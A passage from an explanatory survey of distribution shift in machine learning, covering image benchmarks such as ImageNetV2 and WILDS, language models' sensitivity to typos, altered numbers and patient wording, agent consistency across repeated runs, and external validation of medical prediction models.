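where $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool. With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, the share is 10/14, or 71%. The other 29% is as mixed in quality as the raw candidates. More workers shrink that remainder but never remove it.

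Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image and found averages of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain about 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

A second challenge concerns the scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a photograph may show several ImageNet objects, such as a monitor and a keyboard, while the standard score accepts only one answer. The paper reports more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNetV2 images, against about 16% of the original ones. Across 315 networks, the drop from the original images to ImageNetV2 was 6 to 14 points on the standard score. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less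 than 1 point. It was 0 to 6 points on a score that also rewards finding the other objects.

However, the two label counts came from separate annotation efforts, and an earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found much closer shares, 30.0% and 34.4%. If the later count overstates the difference between the sets, it also overstates how much of the drop the extra objects explain. The original labels also have problems. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the original test set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found that recent networks' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels.

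The two corrections probably overlap, since workers may also be less likely to accept a cluttered photograph, so their effects shouldn't simply be added. Much of the drop in accuracy seems to come from harder or more ambiguous images. But *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports that people classify both sets about equally well, so whatever makes the new images harder affects networks more than people. The experiment also shows that proportional matching can miss important differences, because a careful team using the same source and instructions still missed one large enough to change accuracy by several points.

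### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the old one, the points fell close to a straight line. The fit was even better on a transformed scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})+v.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where the bounds limit how much accuracy can change.

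A simple model can produce such a line. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and give every model a skill $s$. The model classifies the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

which is a straight line in $s$ on the transformed scale. If the new images are harder on average and otherwise similar, every model loses the same amount on that scale. A loss of 0.35 predicts new accuracies of 72.6% for the best network, 42.6% for AlexNet and 23.2% for a method that predates deep networks. The measured values were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. Recht and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration, but one number reproduces three very different systems to within 1.5 points.

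*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. The fit, measured by $R^2$ (1 is a perfect line), was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Neural networks and much older methods lay on the same line. Longer training, different settings or more data from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

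This is more regular than learning theory would suggest. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits the error in deployment, but models with the same training error could still have very different deployment errors within that limit. In these experiments, their deployment errors were nearly the same.

The line also gives a fairer way to compare robustness. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but only by one point, despite a ten-point lead on the familiar ones. They define effective robustness as

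$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the line through ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, the straight-line fit predicts $1.11\times80-20.2=68.6\%$ for a model with 80% standard accuracy. If the model scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

A training method can have positive effective robustness and still lower accuracy on both standard and shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that the method produces. For networks trained on images altered to fool them, effective robustness on difficult frames from short videos averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. On average, these networks were more accurate on the frames than their low standard accuracy would suggest, but less accurate than networks trained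 without the method.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Many of the models used methods designed to resist blur, noise or simulated weather. These methods worked on such artificial changes, but robustness to artificial changes was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2. A developer who tests a camera system on photographs with added digital fog may therefore learn little about how it will perform with a new camera or in a new town.

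Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but it did not do so reliably. One network trained on 300 million images lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with an expected loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images scored 0.23 points below the accuracy expected from its performance on the original test set.

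### Where the line breaks

A result by Miller and colleagues suggests when to expect a linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original inputs and on shifted ones. They consider linear classifiers on two classes of normally distributed inputs, and shift the inputs in a random direction unrelated to the classifiers. With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one any given classifier relies on, so the shift hurts all of them about equally. The line can disappear if the shift depends on what the models have learned. Removing a shortcut is such a shift, since it hurts exactly those models that relied on it.

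One of several failures in their experiments involves Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients, in which the network must detect whether a small patch contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, which is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

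Random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear fit, to an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory predicted.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. On such datasets, a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will miss the most robust one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause. When training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the errors, which lowers its accuracy once the features change.

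A line that fits well overall may hide such a reversal. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on nine-tenths of a shifted test set but lowers it from 60% to 40% on the rest. Its overall accuracy still rises, from 78% to 80.5%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found groups of images on which the line does not hold. A search through enough groups will turn up some exceptions by chance, but the finding is credible because the images in a group had something recognisable in common.

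*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many tests show the line because they leave out shifts that make relying on shortcuts harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A network that has learned to recognise grass will do well on cows from new farms if they also stand on grass. A test made of such photographs includes a shift, but not the change of background that would expose the network's reliance on grass. I would not treat the line as a general law about deployment, because it describes a particular collection of shifts and a developer cannot assume that the next shift will belong to it.

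### WILDS and shifts from real applications

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) wanted tests closer to practical use, so for *WILDS* they worked with specialists in fields such as ecology and medicine to assemble ten datasets, six of them made up of images. Each dataset has a shift between training and test data that arises in real work.

| Dataset | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
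|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images | Country | 0.60 | 0.45 |

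The scores are not comparable between rows. Most are types of accuracy, but the wealth score is a correlation, and the camera-trap score combines precision and recall, weighting rare and common species equally.

It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from the training data. Wheat heads are harder to detect where wheat grows densely, so a detector might do badly in a new country even if its training data had included images from there. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore tried to compare two models on the same kind of test images, with only one model trained on some images of that kind.

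In the satellite dataset, a network has to assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The training data include far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. In one example, accuracy was 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. The benchmark counts only the region with the lowest accuracy, and this score averaged 32.3% over several training runs.

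Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the older training images with images from the later period, keeping the training set about the same size. Accuracy in the worst region rose by 16.3 points to 48.6%. The gain can't come from easier test images or a larger training set, so it is good evidence that the age of the training images caused much of the failure. Other satellite systems may lose more or less accuracy over a few years, depending on how fast the places they cover are changing and what they have to recognise.

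The Camelyon17 comparison is weaker because the higher score comes from the training hospitals and the lower one from a different hospital. Harder images at that hospital could explain some of the 22.9-point gap.

WILDS also cannot show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops in performance. They left out datasets where the shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations.

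Three training methods designed for distribution shift reached between 30.0% and 31.7% accuracy on the satellite images, slightly below the 32.3% of ordinary training. Changing the data improved the satellite system more than changing the training method did. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported similar results on seven other datasets, where carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods.

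### Changing the make-up of the training set

Other experiments keep the test set fixed and vary the training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, using datasets with different proportions of men and women. The networks did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the images, average performance on it was lower than after balanced training. "Representative" here means covering both sexes adequately, because a dataset that matched the proportions of a mostly male clinic would reproduce the problem.

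Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images. The networks became less accurate but stayed on the same line. Random removal keeps the mix of images the same, so this result suggests that effective robustness depends more on the mix than on the number of images.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provided a larger test of that idea. It learned from hundreds of millions of images and their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it needs no further training on the task. CLIP was much more robust than earlier ImageNet models, which could have come from the size of its training set, the use of language, the training objective or the choice of images.

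*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time. Dataset size, language and the training objective explained little or nothing. Switching the training data from captioned ImageNet images to YFCC, a broader collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. Captions still help indirectly, because they make it easy to assemble a large and varied dataset. The experiments did not identify a property of the images that a developer could measure in advance and ask a supplier to provide.

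Miller and colleagues tested networks that had trained on ImageNet but never on CIFAR-10, so nothing in their training favoured the original CIFAR-10 test images over the rebuilt ones. These networks were still less accurate on the rebuilt set, but the gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the original drop therefore seems to come from patterns learned from CIFAR-10, and part from the rebuilt images being harder.

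Broad training data can still contain very little about a particular subject. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often concepts appeared in four large collections of captioned images and compared the counts with models' performance on those concepts. It found that equal gains in performance required multiplying the number of examples. If going from 100 to 1,000 images of a bird species adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points would take 10,000 images.

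This comparison is less direct than the CLIP experiments, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. But it fits Feldman's account of the long tail, and it means that collecting more web images at random is an inefficient way to cover edge cases. A developer who needs pictures of a rare road vehicle would probably do better to search for that vehicle specifically.

### Gaps that have closed and gaps that remain

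Some of the early gaps have largely closed. The ten networks that Anzaku and colleagues found best at recognising several objects in one picture all lost less than 1 point on ImageNetV2 when any valid label counted as correct. Some had been trained on very large outside collections, but others had used only ImageNet images, with a second network supplying labels for different parts of each picture. Richer labels may therefore provide some of the same benefit as extra images.

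Tests made from one model's mistakes can quickly become much easier for newer models. ImageNet-A contains photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

Changes of visual style have been harder to overcome in academic tests. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and researchers usually train on three styles and test on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary training reaches 95.9% accuracy on photographs, but 76.0% on cartoons and 77.1% on sketches. The best figures in its comparison are 98.9% for photographs, 83.7% for cartoons and 81.0% for sketches, and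 no single method achieves all three. These are comparatively small research models. A large vision-language assistant in 2026 has almost certainly been trained on many cartoons and sketches, so the figures are a poor guide to its performance.

What counts as unfamiliar is also harder to define for models like CLIP, which classify images by matching them to words. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scored 33 datasets by how far their images and class names were from those of ImageNet, then tested CLIP on them after further training. Accuracy had almost no correlation with image distance (−0.10) but a correlation of −0.61 with class-name distance, and the average of the two distances predicted accuracy better than either alone. Such a model can apparently fail because the class names are unfamiliar, even when the images look ordinary.

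### Shifts in tables of data

Image experiments mostly study covariate shift, because the correct label for a photograph of a cow is the same in any country. Many systems in lending, hiring and public administration instead use tables with a row for each person and a column for each recorded fact. Two people with the same age, education and working hours may earn quite different amounts in different states, because the table omits local wages and much else. A model trained in one state and used in another then faces concept shift.

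Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that concept shift, in which the right answers for the same inputs change, was the most common kind. Five datasets are too few to establish how common it is everywhere, but the result is a reason not to apply conclusions from image tests to tabular data. Liu and colleagues also warn that earlier findings about which methods work may not hold under concept shift.

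*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the work, reports that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Many of these methods train a model against the worst case within a chosen set of possible distributions. The choice of that set mattered less than basic decisions such as which type of model to use and how to tune it.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the kinds of input whose answers had changed most. A lender could use this search to decide where to collect new outcomes, for instance among self-employed applicants in a region it has just entered.

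## Controlled experiments on language models

The image researchers usually knew which photographs their networks had learned from, so they could collect different ones. Large language models learn from much of the public web, and few developers publish the full list of documents. A question that looks unusual may already appear on a forum in nearly the same words. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a prompt, the text a user sends to a model, is out-of-distribution for that model.

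Researchers have found several ways around this. Some train a small model on text they fully control, so they know what is missing from it. Others take questions that a model can answer, change the wording or the numbers, and see whether it still gets them right. Still others sort real users' prompts by date or place, then train on one part and test on another.

### Typing errors

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, first trained a language model with only 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a controlled collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories contain practically no spelling mistakes, so any misspelt word was new to the model. The model read text one character at a time. Most language models read longer chunks, and a typo can change how a word divides into chunks, which would have confused the comparison.

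The researchers then put typos into a growing share of the words in 50 unused stories and recorded the model's internal activity. They analyzed this activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, here 4,096. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the number of typos, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had a typo. Unfamiliar text therefore measurably changed the model's internal activity, although a feature count doesn't measure whether the model's output got worse.

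Suresh and colleagues added typos to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano is a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and those steps mostly suggested that it had detected the typos. The losses were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions in models' training data, so memorised wording may explain part of the effect.

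Oddly, GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another 6.1 when 75% did. Perhaps the slightest change makes the model get some questions wrong, or perhaps the clean and altered runs differed in some way besides the typos.

Stronger models have the same weakness. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) found that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points with its reasoning mode on. This was 1.6 times the loss with reasoning off, although the two modes were about equally accurate on clean text. The study also found that another kind of typo lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 13 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions was stable; extra filler words did little harm.

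Models of similar size can differ widely in how well they handle typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting 500 user requests by purpose. Typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 1.3 points, its predecessor Qwen2-7B by 11.7 points and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by 25.9 points. The study used a single set of random typos, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between the extremes is too large to be chance. Typing everything in lower case had no measurable effect. Developers can't infer a model's tolerance for typos from its size, so typos belong in the behavioural tests they run before release.

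Similar errors occur naturally in speech recognition. Suresh and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about written passages and about machine transcripts of the same passages read aloud. Its answers exactly matched the reference answers for 60.0% of questions on the clean text and 49.5% on the transcripts. Further training on paired examples raised these figures to 67.9% and 58.3%, so the gap shrank only from 10.5 percentage points to 9.6.

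### New numbers in familiar problems

Much of the debate about altered questions began with GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark in which Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates. *Reason from Future* (2025) describes sets of 50 variants each, with names and quantities swapped and, in harder versions, one or two conditions added. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported lower accuracy across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

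That conclusion was too broad. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. A model that gets one variant of a question right is more likely to get the others right, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models under the original prompt format. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, so they tested harder arithmetic as well as unfamiliar figures. ImageNetV2 had a similar problem because its images were harder than the original ones.

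Barker, Lakha and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) by keeping the new numbers small. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of $48+48/2=72$. The same steps solve the altered version, in which she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of $30+30/5=36$.

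A language model proposed the formula and the new numbers for each problem. Ordinary code then checked that the formula gave the original answer, calculated the new answer and made the edits. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had already solved, and discarded any whose new text looked doubtful. That left 732 problems from GSM8K and 1,597 from MAWPS, a collection of shorter and more regular problems.

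| Model | GSM8K, all originals | GSM8K, altered | MAWPS, all originals | MAWPS, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 25.8, 19.4 and 12.2 points. They measure each drop from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every source problem, but the other two models had not. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000 originals, which is at most 88% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 altered problems are typical of those 1,885, changing the numbers lowered accuracy by at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and, by the same calculation, at most about 12 for Gemma 4.

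Even GPT-OSS's drop is probably overstated, since a model that solves a problem once may fail it on a second attempt with the same numbers. Running the originals again alongside the altered versions would have separated this variation from the effect of the alterations. The selection also explains how all three models could do better on the altered MAWPS problems than on the full original set, which included the problems that GPT-OSS got wrong.

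These models are probably still somewhat sensitive to new numbers on GSM8K, although the automatic checks may have missed a few faulty problems. They have little difficulty with short problems. GPT-OSS solved all 570 altered problems from a third collection, MultiArith.

### How patients describe their symptoms

Medical exam questions describe patients in clinical language that few patients use. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 such questions in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A second model checked that each retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing.

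Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, averaged 63.5% accuracy on cases written in the clinician's voice, and 54.6% and 53.1% on cases written in the two patients' voices. In one case, the patient's version changed "no hallucinations" to "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when given the clinical version, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves hallucinations, when given the patient's version.

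The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's and often added details such as home remedies. Singh and colleagues found that length did not explain the loss of accuracy. In 84 cases the patient's story happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's version. The researchers also generated the patients' versions with more randomness, so they don't claim that voice alone caused the loss.

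Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking hardly helped. Having each model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary and then answer from that summary worked better. In the 11 models that could do this, it cut the average loss from 9.8 points to 4.7.

Current frontier models have done much better in a different test. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and produced six versions of each, including one in an anxious tone, one in dialect and one worded as someone with little education might put it. Across the six Chinese versions, accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Results in English were equally stable.

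Xia also ran every version three times to measure how much the output varied for identical text. On a scale from 0 to 1, outputs from repeated runs had an average word overlap of 0.64. Changing the patient's style lowered this by at most 0.016, well within the 0.05 margin Xia had set in advance. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a test against a preset margin can support the claim that an effect is negligible.

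The difference between the two studies probably has more to do with the cases than with better models, since small models were stable in Xia's test too. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, scored between 54.1% and 57.5% whatever the style, while a MedGemma model of the same size had one of the largest losses in Singh and colleagues' test. Xia's cases were short accounts of common conditions, and the prompt named the hospital department, which narrows down the diagnosis. Singh's exam questions were harder, and the retellings buried the facts in long stories.

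When a frontier model has a complete record of a common illness, then, the patient's style makes no practical difference to its diagnosis. This may not hold in conversations, where an unclear first answer can change which question the system asks next, and so which facts it collects. Xia cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which patients' communication style changed an AI agent's advice.

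### Prompts from other months, users and places

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used prompts that people had actually sent, whereas in all the tests above, researchers or their software rewrote the questions. Its framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for sharing their data.

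Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 opening prompts in English, with their replies. They divided this data separately by time into 12 successive periods, by user into 8 groups based on when each user first appeared and how much they wrote, and by location into 9 places, such as California and Tokyo. They then paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 64 settings for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place, or 192 in all.

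In a typical setting, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned (trained further) one copy of a small model on prompts and replies from Tokyo and another copy on prompts and replies from California. Both copies then answered 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. They used three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 27 shifted training sets, for a total of 81 shifted models. They treat the difference between the training and test data as covariate shift.

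They also measured how far the prompts themselves had changed, mainly with a score called MAUVE. The method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content and groups similar prompts into clusters. Let $P$ be the share of training prompts in each cluster and $Q$ the share of test prompts. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)$, which is zero when $P$ and $R$ are identical and grows as $R$ becomes a worse description of $P$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

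$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right)$$

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical sets score 1, and sets with no cluster in common score close to 0.

MAUVE falls sharply as the overlap between two sets shrinks. With the usual value of the constant, $c=5$, it is 0.5 when 80% of each set lies in shared clusters, in the same proportions, and the rest lies in clusters that the other set lacks. If only 40% lies in shared clusters, it is 0.05, so a score of 0.05 is compatible with a good deal of overlap.

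| What differs | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples from the whole collection had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so the prompts clearly differ by time, user group and place. Some of the difference between places may be due to language, since at least one French prompt from Paris passed the English filter.

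Seegmiller and Preum summarise the effect on performance as a "73% average loss", meaning that the shifted model lost 73% of comparisons, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model could lose most comparisons narrowly and still give useful replies. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, so that share is the right baseline, not zero. For shifts in time, the baseline would be about 41%, and the shifted models lost 44%. Older training prompts therefore had a small average effect, though it tended to grow with the delay.

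The shifted models hardly ever won when the shift was in user group or place. The size of the shift, as measured by MAUVE, doesn't explain this, because user group had the smallest shift of the three, which also included time. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, yet the Tokyo models lost 77% of their comparisons on Californian prompts.

The design partly explains this. In the time settings, the matched model trained on everything up to the test period, so its data came largely from the same months as the shifted model's. In the other settings, the two models' data came from entirely different groups or places. The matched model may also have had an unfair advantage in those other settings. Seegmiller and Preum separated training and test data by prompt, not by person, and they noticed that heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with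 small changes. A matched model could therefore have trained on near copies of its test prompts. Testing only on users absent from the training data would show how much of the 87% and 88% remains without this advantage.

These results are weak evidence about frontier systems, because each fine-tuned model learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from one population, while a frontier model learns from a far broader mix. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its current customers' messages and then expands to a new country. Such a company has good reason to monitor incoming prompts for this kind of change. Using a 14-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one would not have helped, because both lost about equally often.

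### Agents on repeated runs

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency separately from accuracy. They ran agents based on 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They turned off deliberate randomness for models with that option, though outputs can still vary because of rounding and server load.

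If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

A task that an agent always solves or always fails contributes 1 to the consistency score, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another has an 80% chance of solving each task. Both have 80% accuracy, but over many runs the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.36. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of tasks that succeed on every run. Over five runs, this share is 80% for the first agent and $0.8^5$, or about 33%, for the second.

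Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An agent would score 0.85 if one run in five had a different outcome on about a quarter of its tasks and the other tasks never varied. That much variation is a serious problem for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, but a smaller one if a person checks its work. High consistency isn't always good. The least accurate agent, which is 16.7% accurate, scores 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

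Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability across the study's models, which span two years. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Early versions of the study understated consistency because an error in the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Princeton University has corrected the error, and the general trend remains.

Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. Only 2 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their original accuracy on the reworded tasks. When the researchers instead made the agents' tools fail at random, 12 of the 15 did. Ordinary variation in phrasing was thus a bigger problem for these agents than the technical faults tested.

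Average scores can completely hide this instability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 identical tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for the agent GPT-Sol and 46% for the agent Sonnet. Average scores barely moved, because tasks that had succeeded the first time tended to go worse and tasks that had failed tended to go better. The same effect would have lowered GPT-OSS's score on maths problems that Barker and colleagues chose because the model had solved them once.

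Newer models can be quite consistent on simpler tasks. In Xia's study, GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis in all three runs 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79.8% for the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. But diagnosing from a complete record takes a single step, while an agent takes many steps and so has many more chances to diverge between runs.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that more accurate agents were also more consistent on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Rabanser and colleagues had found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The two findings are compatible, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If average accuracy is $a$, outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$. The five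 agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested over repeated runs had an average accuracy of 93%, so their outcome consistency had to be at least 0.74. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 0.

CORE-Bench is also good evidence that a change of subject no longer reduces strong agents' performance much on this kind of work. The main version has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, where researchers organise their code and papers differently. The same 12 agents averaged 94% on the main version and 91% on the new one, a difference of less than one task in 19.

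## Medical prediction systems tested at new hospitals

Medical prediction systems have sometimes lost far more accuracy at new hospitals than the CORE-Bench agents, which lost little on unfamiliar subjects. Researchers measure this loss by external validation, which means testing the finished system on patients from outside its original data.

### How external validation works

Researchers first finalize the model, including the score at which it raises an alert. They then include every eligible patient at the new hospital over some period, instead of picking only clear cases, and decide who had the disease by a rule that doesn't use the model's scores. For an early-warning system, they should count only scores from before the disease began, because a later warning is of little use.

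Finally, researchers compare the scores with what happened to the patients. AUROC measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Two other measures describe the alerts doctors would see at the chosen threshold: sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Researchers may also check calibration, because a model can rank patients well and still overstate every risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% fall ill.

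Testing on a held-out sample from the original hospital can't replace testing at a new one. The held-out patients went through the same scanners as the training patients, their doctors had the same habits in ordering tests, and the same office coded their diagnoses for billing. A shortcut based on any of these will work on both the training data and the held-out sample.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

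Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of US hospitals. Its sepsis model runs inside that software and regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from 0 to 100. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Epic built it with data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

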